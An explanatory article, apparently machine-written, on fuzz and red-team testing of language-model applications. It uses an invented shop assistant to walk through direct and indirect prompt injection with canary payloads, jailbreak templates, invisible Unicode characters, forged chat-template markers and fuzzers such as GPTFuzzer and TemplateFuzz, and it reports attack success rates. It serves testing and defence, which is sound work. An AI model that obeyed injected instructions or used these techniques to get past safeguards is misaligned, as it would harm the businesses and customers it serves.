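# Fuzz testing and red-team testing of generative AI systems with malformed, malicious and personal-data inputs

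## What are fuzz testing and red-team testing of a language model?

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of generated or altered inputs and checks for failures. In red-team testing, people or programs act as attackers and look for ways to make a system fail. Fuzzing comes from research on operating systems in the late 1980s, and red teaming comes from security work, where hired attackers probe an organisation's networks and staff. Developers and auditors now apply both to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another.

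Fuzz testing and red-team testing usually cover the whole application, not only the model. A company that puts a chatbot on its website, for example, surrounds the model with instructions, documents, tools and ordinary code, and a malformed or malicious input can do damage in any of them.

### The origin of fuzzing

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace fuzz testing to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a dial-up line. Rain had affected the line, so stray characters kept appearing among the typed commands, and some of them crashed the programs that received them. The crashes were more surprising than the noise, because a basic utility should reject meaningless input with an error message.

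In autumn 1988, Barton Miller assigned his graduate operating-systems class a project to test UNIX utilities with random input. The team wrote a program called fuzz that generated streams of random characters, fed them to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX, and traced the crashes to their causes. They tested only one utility on one of the seven versions. Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed, depending on the system. The results appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990.

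In testing, an oracle is the method for deciding whether a run passed or failed, and Miller's was very coarse. A program failed if it crashed, which a script detected by looking for the "core" file that UNIX leaves behind, or if it hung, meaning that it seemed to loop forever. Otherwise it passed, even if it responded nonsensically or exited silently, as UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* points out. Because these criteria were so simple, the team could automate nearly all the testing and compare different vendors' systems.

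Testing with random characters continued to find bugs in later studies. Miller and a larger team repeated the study in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) and still crashed many utilities. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) ran the original tools and a modern fuzzer on ten Linux utilities. They tested the latest human-written version of each utility and a new version that an AI coding agent had written from the manual. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 of them in the human-written programs.

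### The fuzzing loop

Most random files fail the first check of a program that expects a particular format, so the code behind that check never runs. Later fuzzers get further by starting from a seed, an existing input, and altering it. The best known is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013 and which a community of developers continues as AFL++. With some housekeeping left out, AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* gives this loop:

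1. Take an input from a queue, which at the start holds only the tester's seeds.
2. Trim it as far as possible without changing how the program behaves.
3. Apply a mutation, a rule that turns one test input into another. AFL++ flips bits, adds small numbers to bytes, deletes or duplicates blocks and splices two inputs together.
4. Execute the program on the result. If it crashes or hangs, save the input as a failure.
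5. If the program took a step between two points in its code that no earlier input had produced, put the new input in the queue, where it serves as a seed.

For the last step, AFL needs small probes, called instrumentation, that a special compiler adds to the program to record which parts of the code ran. Testers call this record code coverage. The resulting queue usually holds 1,000 to 10,000 inputs, according to AFL's *technical details*.

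Zalewski's post *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) shows how retained inputs help a fuzzer. He gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello" and a program that reads JPEG images. The program rejected both the file and a copy in which AFL had changed the first byte to 0xff, but the copy made the program take a slightly different path, so AFL kept it. Working from that copy, AFL found the second byte of a JPEG header, then the tables that an image needs. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, it had produced a valid image that was blank, grey and three pixels wide. Blind mutation would have needed to make dozens of correct changes at once. However, if a program compares a long password-like string in a single operation, a partly correct guess produces no new coverage, so the fuzzer can't build up the string step by step.

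Random fuzzing, the older method, is still useful alongside coverage-guided fuzzing. In tests by Shafique and colleagues, AFL++ found ten crashes that the random tools missed, and the random tools found seven that AFL++ missed. Three of those seven were in a program that the AFL++ set-up could not run.

### The parts of a language-model application

Suppose a shop called Copperline sells kitchen appliances online and has an assistant on its website to answer customers. The shop rents the model from a developer. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, the shop tells the assistant to discuss only Copperline's products and orders, never give one customer's details to another, and refund no more than £50 without involving a member of staff. A retrieval system searches manuals, the returns policy and customer reviews, and adds the best-matching passages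 to the model's input. The assistant has three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and handle email. The model requests a tool by writing a structured command, which ordinary code executes. The assistant is therefore an agent, an application in which the model chooses and calls tools over several steps. Filters check the text going in and coming out, and more code assembles the prompt, displays the answer and keeps logs.

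Copperline controls the system prompt. It does not control most of the other text that reaches the model.

| Where text enters | Who can write it | Example at Copperline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's message | Anyone who opens the chat page | A question about a late delivery |
| Uploaded file | The same people | A PDF of a receipt |
| Retrieved document | Staff, suppliers, any reviewer | A review of a toaster |
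| Tool result | Whoever wrote the record or message | The delivery note on an order, an incoming email |
| Stored history | Anyone whose text was in an earlier conversation | A summary of last week's chat |

*AI security testing*, a guide from the non-profit OWASP, adds messages from other agents to the inputs to test, though Copperline receives none. OWASP, which also ranks the main risks of such applications (most recently in 2026), recommends forging a document's author, date or source to see whether the application then treats the document as more trustworthy. The model's reply can also be unsafe, because the web page that displays it may treat part of it as a link or as code.

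### Three classes of input

Malformed inputs are broken rather than malicious. For example, a customer might paste a 200,000-character message or upload half a PDF, or the order system might time out and return a record that stops mid-line. The assistant should report the problem and carry on, but it might instead hang, send the refund tool a command with the amount missing, or invent the rest of the order.

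Someone who writes a malicious input is trying to get something from the system. The part of the input that carries the unwanted instruction is called the payload. In a harmless test, the payload is only an instruction to output a marker. For example, a tester types a request to disregard the shop's rules and end the reply with LANTERN-4471. This marker is a canary, a unique invented string that proves a leak or an obeyed instruction if it appears later. If the reply contains it, the tester has achieved a prompt injection, which is text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions. This is a direct prompt injection because the user typed it.

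In an indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document or a tool result. Here the tester posts a toaster review that contains the same request. A week later, Rosa Lindqvist, an invented customer, asks which toaster to buy. The system retrieves the review, and the reply she gets ends in LANTERN-4471, though she may never learn why.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. It differs from a prompt injection, though the two often go together. Developers don't train models to refuse toaster refunds, so an attacker who wants an undeserved refund from Copperline needs an injection but not a jailbreak. OWASP includes jailbreak attempts among the inputs for its prompt-injection tests, so a report that uses only one of the terms may cover both.

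Personal data, the third class, is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. For example, Rosa pastes her card number into the chat, and it ends up in a log that the whole support team can read. Another customer asks about an order, and the lookup tool returns Rosa's address with it. Models also memorise some of their training text, including personal details, closely enough that a user can recover it. OWASP describes the disclosure of sensitive data as a form of prompt injection, which is too narrow because Rosa's card number and address were both exposed without an attack.

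A single test can combine more than one class of input. For example, a review might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to email Rosa's phone number to a stranger.

### What changes when the program is a language model

Miller's oracle is nearly useless for most of these failures because it checks only for crashes and hangs. An assistant that emails Rosa's number to a stranger would pass. OWASP advises pairing each attack input with its own check, such as a search pattern for the data that should stay secret. For actions, it recommends checking downstream systems, which at Copperline means the refund ledger and the outgoing mail, rather than the wording of the reply. Searching for a canary can still give a false positive. If the assistant warns Rosa that a review contains the odd string LANTERN-4471, a plain text search wrongly records a successful attack. When no pattern will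 work, testers use people or a judge, which is a language model or classifier that acts as the oracle and also makes mistakes.

Weak checks can also hide many faults in ordinary software. When Shafique and colleagues had an agent rewrite the utility `less`, 1,217 of the agent's 1,221 tests passed even though eleven command-line options did nothing. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

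AFL++ reports a "stability" score, which measures how consistently a program behaves when given the same input again, and most programs score 100%. Language-model applications are usually less consistent because they pick each token partly at random, so a single run is weak evidence of how they will behave. If an attack has a one-in-twenty chance of working, one run misses it 95% of the time, twenty independent runs miss it 36% of the time, and only with 59 runs does the chance of missing it fall below 5%. OWASP asks testers to repeat runs and report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

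Code coverage, the signal that guided a fuzzer from "hello" to a JPEG, is little help in testing a model. The code that runs the model performs much the same arithmetic whether the reply grants a refund or refuses it, and only the numbers differ. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes the general limit of feedback-driven fuzzing as "adaptivity without semantic grounding". The fuzzer adapts to which code ran but has no account of what the behaviour means. That is acceptable for an image parser but not for a chatbot, where meaning is most of what there is to test. Coverage is still useful for the ordinary code around the model, such as the part that opens Rosa's PDF, but a fuzzer testing the model itself needs some other reason to keep an input. GPTFuzzer, which borrows AFL's loop, keeps the prompts that a judge scores as successful. Models are also slow to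 fuzz. AFL++'s documentation describes more than 500 executions a second as desirable, and the JPEG took several hundred million in all, whereas each reply from a model may take seconds and cost money.

The last difference makes prompt injection possible. A well-written database program sends the command and the customer's text separately, and the database never executes the text. A language model has no such separation. Copperline's code joins the system prompt, the toaster review, the order record and Rosa's question into one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each part begins. Developers train models to give the parts different weight, but this learned tendency can fail, so instructions can enter wherever data does. OWASP therefore wants testers to check whether the prompt template sets retrieved text apart from trusted instructions, and to send forged tool commands straight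 to the code that executes them, bypassing the model. If the £50 limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, a forged command to refund £500 will go through.

### Where fuzzing and red teaming meet

A red-teamer at Copperline starts from something an attacker would want, like a refund on somebody else's order, and tries whatever might work, such as a sob story, a forged receipt, a planted review, or ten friendly messages before the real request. OWASP warns that resistance to a single message does not predict resistance over a long conversation. A fuzzer sends thousands of variants of a message without aiming for a particular result and records which ones cause failures, including failures that no attacker would have thought to seek.

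People are good at red teaming but slow. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports that manual red teaming requires skilled staff and long preparation and gives uneven coverage, and it describes automation as the response. Much of that automation is fuzzing directed at a goal. OWASP's procedure collects known attacks as seeds, tailors them to the application, and then mutates them by swapping in synonyms, encoding the text or changing its format. Other automated red-teaming systems give an attacking model the goal and let it write a prompt, read the reply and try again.

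According to OWASP, the variations measure how much effort it takes to get past the filters. That matters when the concern is a bored customer trying to get an embarrassing screenshot, but much less when the harm is severe, because a determined attacker will make the effort.

How far a tester can steer the search depends on their access to the system. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs, which are all an outsider has on Copperline's chat page. Grey-box testing also uses some internal signals, as AFL does. Copperline's staff can do this because they can see which documents the retrieval system picked and which tools the model called. White-box testing uses the model's weights and activations (the numbers it learned in training and those it computes for each input). Copperline cannot do this because it rents its model. An attack that needs the weights is also weak evidence of what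 an outsider could do through the chat page. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, also includes attackers' capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Testers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that the oracle counts as successful. The two measures can differ widely. If a team attacks 40 tasks ten times each and succeeds 20 times, across 15 of the tasks, the rate is 5% of attempts but 37.5% of tasks. Srivastava and colleagues caution that the rate also varies between sessions and depends on the choice of attacks. They give the example of a banking chatbot, which needs to be tested with attacks about banking; a low success rate for generic prompts would be of little use to the bank.

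## Which malformed inputs break an application?

Before the model processes a message to Copperline's assistant, the website decodes the message's bytes into characters, Copperline's code places the characters in a prompt, and a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens. The model's reply then passes through more code, which may turn it into a tool command. A malformed input can cause a failure at any of these steps, and the repair depends on where the failure occurs. A patch can permanently remove a fault in ordinary code, but if the model is at fault, retraining it or rewording the prompt may only make the failure rarer, and it's hard to show that the failure is gone. Testers can often tell whether the code or the model is at fault by replacing the model with a stub, a few lines of code that return a fixed reply. If the failure still happens, the fault is in the code.

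### Text encoding

Unicode, the standard character set, gives every character a number. Two strings can look identical on a screen and contain different numbers. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploit this in four ways:

- Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, take up no room on the screen.
- Lookalike letters, or homoglyphs, come from different alphabets. When the team replaced one Latin "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter, Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father".
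- Reordering marks, which exist for Arabic and Hebrew, change the order of display. A sentence that appeared to send money to account 1234 contained the digits 4321, and the French translation had 4321.
- Deletion characters, such as the backspace, remove a neighbouring character from the display but not from the stored text. They cut a classifier's toxicity score for an insult from 96.8% to 8.2%.

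A single such change considerably weakened vulnerable systems, and three broke most of them. Such changes also disrupted search. Google found about 990 million results for "The meaning of life", but none after the team added 250 invisible characters to the query.

Boucher and colleagues tested translators, classifiers and search engines rather than chatbots, but an application like Copperline's contains a search engine and often a classifier that filters abusive messages. Phone networks don't clean the text, at least for SMS and its successor RCS. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that messages with invisible or lookalike characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS.

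Chat models seem less vulnerable to invisible text. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, trivia questions with an instruction hidden in invisible characters. Without tools or hints, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool that ran Python code, the rate was 0 to 11%. It approached 100% for some models only when they had the tool and the system prompt pointed out the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. Someone who posts a toaster review can't edit the system prompt. On this evidence, invisible characters are a bigger problem for Copperline's filter and search than for its model.

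Deleting every zero-width character would damage legitimate messages because, as Graves points out, some Indic scripts and combined emoji need these characters. One form of Unicode normalisation, which converts equivalent characters to a single version, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged. Tests for the cleaning code therefore need to include real Hindi messages as well as hostile messages, and to check that the real ones come through undamaged.

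### The tokenizer

Text can lead to garbled or invented output if it contains a token that the model hardly ever processed in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call these under-trained tokens, and the best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text. The model then trains on a larger and often different collection, so a string that is common in the sample but rare in the collection becomes an under-trained token.

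Land and Bartolo's results support this explanation. They confirmed 10 under-trained tokens among 993 candidates in GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same data as its tokenizer. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data.

Their detection method has three steps:

1. Set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce and tokens that hold only part of a character.
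2. Rank the rest using the model's weights. Each token has an input vector, and in many models the vector stays near zero if training has hardly touched it, so its length serves as the score. If a model uses the same vectors for input and output, average the vectors of tokens known to be unused to get *u*, then compute 1 − (*e*·*u*)/(|*e*||*u*|) for each token's vector *e*. A small value is suspicious.
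3. Prompt the model to repeat each of the top 2% of candidates. A token counts as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

The researchers also ran the third step on OLMo's whole vocabulary. This confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens, including 175 they had already found by testing only the top 2%. Across models, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

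Copperline can't inspect its rented model's weights, but it can ask the model to repeat every product name and supplier code in its catalogue. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows the trouble such strings can cause. A model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" and a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome". The paper also cites reports of similar tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It counts 22,026 bad tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Most of the gap probably arises because Tang and colleagues count a token as bad if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and models often miscount the letters even in familiar words.

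They also show that deleting the merge rules that produce bad tokens can make things worse. In Llama, this fixed 36.8% of the bad tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, raising the overall failure rate from 17.2% to 18.9%. In a Qwen model, removing the token "rastructure" broke "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer builds from it. GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules alone and, after tokenization, replaces each bad token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. Across ten models, it fixed 85.1% of the bad tokens and broke no normal ones. Although the problem comes from the model's training, the repair is ordinary code that only whoever runs the tokenizer can install.

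### Reserved markers

A chat template assembles the model's input and marks the boundaries between its parts with reserved tokens. If a customer types the written form of one of these tokens, a tokenizer may convert it into the reserved token itself, and the model then receives what looks like a genuine boundary.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 widely downloaded chat tokenizers in *Nameless Tokenization* and could forge a marker in all of them. The usual remedy is an option that splits such markers into ordinary tokens, but markers could still be forged in 56.6% of the tokenizers with it on. The option affects only tokens that the configuration declares "special", and many configurations don't declare the markers for tool calls and tool results. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*.

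Zhan and colleagues tested how much reserved tokens themselves contribute to an attack. They put an instruction with forged markers in a tool result and encoded the same text in two ways, one with reserved tokens and one with ordinary tokens, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Llama-3.1-8B called the attacker's tool in 97.8% of cases with reserved tokens and 39.7% with ordinary tokens. The difference was between 39 and 66 percentage points on three of the four model families. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, it was at most 8 points, but it grew to 50 when the researchers prevented the model from reasoning before it acted.

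Reserved tokens made much less difference when Yang and colleagues forged a user turn inside a user message. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time with reserved tokens, 92.8% without them, and 93.0% with a misspelled imitation of the marker. The system prompt in that test stated only the task. When they added a sentence telling Llama-3.1-8B to treat the user's message as data, a plain injection worked 4.1% of the time, a forged turn with reserved tokens 98.3%, and the same turn without them 50.0%. Reserved tokens seem to matter most when something else already makes the model less likely to follow the injected text.

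Nameless tokenization, a fix proposed by Yang and colleagues, processes message text with a separate encoder that cannot produce reserved tokens. It also preserves the text, whereas a filter that deletes markers would ruin a question about them. But it doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to the text, and attacks that imitated a system message succeeded more often after the fix (68.0%, up from 46.9%). Zhan and colleagues tested the more conventional defence of encoding markers as ordinary tokens, and an attacker who searched for alternative spellings came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the undefended success rate.

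An application's own template code can have a similar fault, and testers can look for it without running a model. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) passes forged markers through the escaping function of Handlebars, a common templating library, and counts how many come out unchanged. Escaping designed for web pages rewrites characters such as angle brackets but leaves square brackets unchanged, so it blocks forged markers for only some models.

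### TemplateFuzz

Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TemplateFuzz*, fuzz the chat template itself. Their program starts from a model's default template and applies five mutation rules, alone or in combination, with another language model writing most of the replacement text:

| Part of the template | Mutation | Success of the rule alone on Llama2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System message | Replace it with a hostile instruction | 28.8% |
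| Earlier conversation | Insert an invented exchange | 60.4% |
| Speaker label | Relabel or delete it, for example marking a user's question as a system message | 27.3% |
| Boundary marker | Replace or delete it | 55.2% |
| Opening of the reply | Start the reply with agreement, or delete the cue | 55.6% |

Each percentage is the share of 520 harmful requests that the model answered when given the best template. All five rules together reached 95.6%. The search favours templates that elicit harmful answers without reducing the model's score on ordinary exam questions.

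TemplateFuzz reports an average success rate of 98.2% on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A request counts as answered if any of five templates worked. The best single template averaged 90.5%, which was 21.3 points ahead of GPTFuzzer and 22.1 ahead of TurboFuzzLLM, which both mutate prompts, and 47.9 ahead of ChatBug, which makes cruder changes to templates. Exam accuracy fell by 1.1% on average. The program picked its best templates using the same 520 requests used to report the results, so success on new requests could be lower. Its automatic oracle also wrongly counted 8% of refusals as successes in a hand-labelled sample.

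These rates apply to someone who can edit the template, which on an open model is whoever runs it. That person could also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the attack gives them little new ability. A more worrying case is a company that downloads a model from a stranger, because the template comes as a file with the model and few people read it. Copperline's customers can't edit the template. Copperline can write the system message and, with many providers, the earlier conversation, but the provider controls the rest.

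To test five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Shen and colleagues had to paste mutated templates into ordinary prompts. The best template succeeded on 40% to 100% of 100 requests, depending on the model, and the best five together succeeded on 80% to 100%. This experiment is closer to what a Copperline customer could attempt, though the models are now old.

### Length and cost

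Some inputs are harmful only because they take a lot of computation to process. Boucher and colleagues used invisible characters to at least double models' response times. In Graves's test, one encoding turned a twelve-character instruction into 96 invisible characters. A limit on visible length would not count these, so the limit needs to be in tokens.

Chat history multiplies the cost, because an application usually resends the whole conversation with every new message. If someone pastes 200,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 tokens, into Copperline's chat and then says "thanks" twenty times, Copperline pays to process that text 21 times, which is over a million tokens. Costs can also grow when a small PDF expands to thousands of pages, a user requests an endless list, or an agent keeps retrying a tool that always fails.

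Testers can use elapsed time, token count and the number of tool calls as simple oracles for all of this. They should try inputs just below, at and just above each limit, because the code that enforces the limit can be wrong. For example, code that shortens an overlong conversation by cutting from the beginning may remove the system prompt, along with the shop's rules. These limits all belong in ordinary code, like the £50 limit on refunds.

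### Commands between the model and its tools

Models usually write tool commands in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. A refund command might contain an order number and an amount. The following commands could all get past careless code at Copperline, which is supposed to stop refunds over £50:

| Command | What can go wrong | What the code should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops after "amount" because the reply reached its length limit | Repair code fills in a default amount | Reject it and allow a limited number of retries |
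| Gives the amount as the text "45.00" | The comparison with 50 crashes or gives a wrong answer | Accept only numbers |
| Gives two amounts, 5 and 500 | One program checks the 5 and another pays the 500 | Reject repeated names |
| Gives the amount as NaN ("not a number") | The check "is it more than 50?" returns false, so the refund proceeds | Accept only finite amounts within the limit |

NaN is easy to overlook because it isn't valid JSON, but Python's standard parser accepts it by default. Many providers can force a model's output to follow a given structure. This prevents most of these errors, but a well-formed command can still refer to the wrong customer's order.

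Malformed data can also come from the systems an application queries. If the order system returns half a record, Copperline's code should give the model a clear error message instead of the fragment. It is a code fault if the code passes on the fragment, and a model fault if the model gets the error message but still invents a delivery date.

### Generating the inputs

Random generators, like Miller's, are quick to write, but a grammar-based generator gets past more of a program's checks because it builds inputs from rules. Under these rules, a refund command might contain an order number and an amount, with the amount written as digits, a point and two more digits. The generator can produce thousands of valid commands, then break one rule at a time so that the rest of each command still passes the checks.

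*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 Unicode control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found that 130 had no visible effect. Those 130 are a useful starting set, though some may show up in other programs. garak, a scanner for language models, includes a probe that generates all four kinds of change from *Bad Characters*.

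In property-based testing, the tester writes a property, which is a statement that should hold for every input, and a library such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates inputs to find one that violates it. Yang and colleagues used the property that no message text should become a reserved token. They generated 16,415 altered markers with changed capitals, extra spaces, invisible characters and different Unicode forms. Without a defence, 27.3% produced a reserved token, and with the usual option 5.1% still did. None did with nameless tokenization or with filters that search for the markers. The encoder's design guarantees this result for nameless tokenization, but the filters might still miss inputs outside this test.

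### A worked example

Copperline's code puts each customer review into the prompt between the lines START REVIEW and END REVIEW. To stop reviewers from faking the end line, the code deletes every END REVIEW from the review. It then removes invisible characters and assembles the prompt.

**Property.** Whatever the review contains, the assembled prompt has END REVIEW in it exactly once.

The generator joins up to twenty randomly chosen pieces, which can be ordinary words, fragments or whole copies of the two lines, line breaks or invisible characters. The tests don't use a model, so thousands of them run in seconds and give the same results every time.

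One failing input is a generated review containing 140 characters about toasters. It has END REVIEW in the middle, with two invisible characters between END and the space. These characters keep the deletion step from matching the phrase. The next step removes them, so the prompt then contains END REVIEW twice.

**Reduction.** The testing library deletes parts of the input and keeps each deletion that leaves the test failing. It removes the toasters, then one of the invisible characters. The remaining eleven characters are END REVIEW with one invisible character inside. Removing any one of them makes the test pass, so the developer can see that the two cleaning steps are in the wrong order.

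The developer swaps the steps and reruns the test, which fails on a new input, END END REVIEWREVIEW. Deleting "END REVIEW" from the middle joins the remaining pieces into another copy. The developer could repeat the deletion until no copies remain, but a customer who innocently wrote "end review" in capitals would still lose those words. A better fix is to stop deleting text and add a long random code to both lines, with a new code for every request. Reviewers can't predict the code, so they can't write the real end line. The property now applies to the line with its code, and the developer adds a second property, that the visible text of a review stays unchanged. Both failing inputs stay in the regression suite, the fixed set of tests that runs after every change.

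That repairs the code, but a model may still treat a plain END REVIEW as the end of the review, just as misspelled markers fooled the models that Yang and colleagues tested. Measuring how often this happens requires tests with the real model. Reducing a failing input is also harder with the real model, because a deletion may appear to fix a failure that just didn't occur on that run, so each step needs repeated runs.

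### Comparing two outputs

Many inputs have no recorded right answer to test against. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether two outputs relate to each other as expected. Suppose Rosa Lindqvist asks for a refund on a broken kettle, and the tester resends her request with "kettle" misspelled as "ketle". The tester may not know whether Rosa deserves the refund, but the decision should be the same both times. Other changes to the input should change the output. If raising the kettle's price from £40 to £60 puts it over the limit for automatic refunds, the assistant should refer the request to a member of staff.

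CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, made this approach popular for language software. It has invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same, and directional tests, in which the output should change in a particular way. PromptBench (2023) altered the prompts of large language models in similar ways, with typos, swapped synonyms, irrelevant sentences and rewordings.

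Formatting that a person would ignore can change results. Shen and colleagues compared exam accuracy on the same questions with and without the default chat template. Without it, accuracy fell by 30.2% on Llama3-8B and 22.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only 3.6% on the newer Qwen3-8B. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, capitalising the first letter of a forged marker made of ordinary tokens cut the attack's success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on the other models. A model that is barely affected by one change may therefore be sensitive to another, so Copperline would have to test its own relations on the model it rents.

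The relation has to be true, or the test produces false alarms. A random typo can turn "not broken" into "now broken" or alter a digit in an order number, and either might rightly change the decision. The generator should leave numbers, names and negations alone, and a person should read a sample of the altered messages. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester also needs to send the original request several times to see how often the decision changes without a typo.

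If typos do change refund decisions, Copperline could use the model only to extract the order number and the reason from Rosa's message, and use ordinary code to apply the refund policy. A typo could still cause an extraction error, but the code can check the order number against Rosa's account and prompt her to confirm the reason before issuing a refund.

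## How does a fuzzer search for malicious prompts?

Random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense, and nobody can write a grammar for messages that persuade a model to do something it should refuse, as they can for refund commands. Fuzzers for malicious prompts therefore usually use a language model to rewrite prompts.

Fuzzers also need a signal that shows which rewrites to build on, as code coverage does for AFL. A refusal is much less informative than code coverage, because a prompt that almost worked and a hopeless one often get the same reply. Fuzzers developed since 2023 are designed to waste fewer queries on hopeless prompts or to find a better signal than the reply.

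### GPTFuzzer's loop

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, adapted AFL's loop to jailbreaks. Their inputs are templates. A template is a block of text, usually an invented scenario, with a slot for a harmful question, so a tester can reuse it with any question. The loop has six steps:

1. Fill a pool with seeds. The team used 77 templates that people had written and posted online.
2. Select a seed from the pool.
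3. Mutate it. A language model, in this case ChatGPT, rewrites the seed in one of five ways.
4. Query the target. The fuzzer puts a question into the new template and sends the result to the model under test.
5. Judge the reply. A small classifier, which the team trained on replies they had labelled by hand, counts a reply as a success if it contains the prohibited content, even alongside a warning.
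6. Keep the new template in the pool if it succeeded, and discard it otherwise. Then return to step 2, until the budget of queries runs out.

Suppose a tester at Copperline has a harmless seed, a message claiming that the shop is checking its label printer and needs every reply to end in LANTERN-4471. The table shows how each of the five mutations might change it. The last column gives results for harmful questions on Llama-2-7B when the fuzzer could use only that mutation.

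| Mutation | What the rewriting model does | Copperline's seed afterwards | Success with this mutation alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generate similar | Writes a new story in the same style | A stocktake replaces the printer check | 37% |
| Crossover | Merges two seeds | The printer check is part of a staff training day | 47% |
| Expand | Adds text at the beginning | A paragraph about the new printer comes first | 39% |
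| Shorten | Condenses the text | One sentence about the printer remains | 23% |
| Rephrase | Keeps the meaning and changes the words | The "label printer" becomes a "labelling machine" | 32% |

Each percentage is the share of 100 questions that the model answered when given the best template from the search. The best template found with all five mutations scored 60%, compared with 20% for the best of the 77 human-written templates.

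A fuzzer can find working prompts even when its seeds are templates that failed. For 46 of the questions, none of the human-written templates had succeeded on Llama-2-7B. Starting from the five best templates, the fuzzer found a working prompt for all 46, after an average of 22 queries per question. When it started only from templates that had never worked on any question, it still succeeded on 21 of the 46, with a limit of 500 queries per question. Yu, Lin and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the model against the exact wording of some templates, but that the underlying trick still worked.

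These success rates are history. The targets, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 2, date from 2023.

### Choosing the next seed

In the main experiment, the fuzzer could send 50,000 queries and tried each new template on all 100 questions, so it could test only 500 templates. With so few tries, the choice of which seed to mutate next matters a lot.

One of the selection rules in GPTFuzzer gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

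score = *r* + *c* · √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r* is the seed's average reward, which in this experiment is the share of questions that its mutants broke. *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the fuzzer has selected this seed, and *c* is a constant. The second term favors seeds that the fuzzer has rarely tried. Researchers call the rule UCB, for upper confidence bound.

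Suppose *N* is 100 and *c* is 0.5. The fuzzer has tried the printer seed 40 times, with an average reward of 0.30. Its bonus is 0.24, so it scores 0.54. The fuzzer has tried the stocktake seed 4 times, with an average reward of 0.10. Its bonus is 0.68, so it scores 0.78 and the fuzzer picks it, despite its lower average reward. If these were the only two seeds and the stocktake seed's average stayed at 0.10, the fuzzer would pick it eight times in a row before switching to the printer seed.

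The rule can keep choosing from one lineage (a seed and its descendants). Every successful mutant joins the pool as a new seed with *n* = 0, where the bonus is largest (1.52 in this example). If the printer seed succeeds early, the fuzzer tries its offspring next, then their offspring, and the pool fills with variations on a printer check. Yu, Lin and colleagues drew the family tree of a search under UCB and found it extremely lopsided.

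Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The human-written seeds are the first branches of a tree, and each mutant hangs from the template it came from. The fuzzer starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest score, repeating this until it reaches a template with no children. It mutates that template and credits the reward to every template on the path. The team made two changes to the standard method:

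- At each step down the tree, the fuzzer stops with probability *p* and mutates the template it has reached. Otherwise it would never again mutate a good template that already had offspring.
- A success earns less on a longer path. The fuzzer subtracts α times the path's length from the reward, but never lets a success earn less than β. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, for example, a reward of 0.40 counts as 0.30 on a path of two and 0.10 on a path of eight. Long lineages therefore lose their lead, and the search returns to neglected seeds.

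The best template reached 60% with MCTS-Explore, 55% with UCB, 37% with random selection and 29% when the fuzzer took the seeds in turn. The team doesn't report how much the results varied over repeated runs, so the five-point lead over UCB could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the larger gap between either method and random selection.

### PromptFuzz and prompt injection

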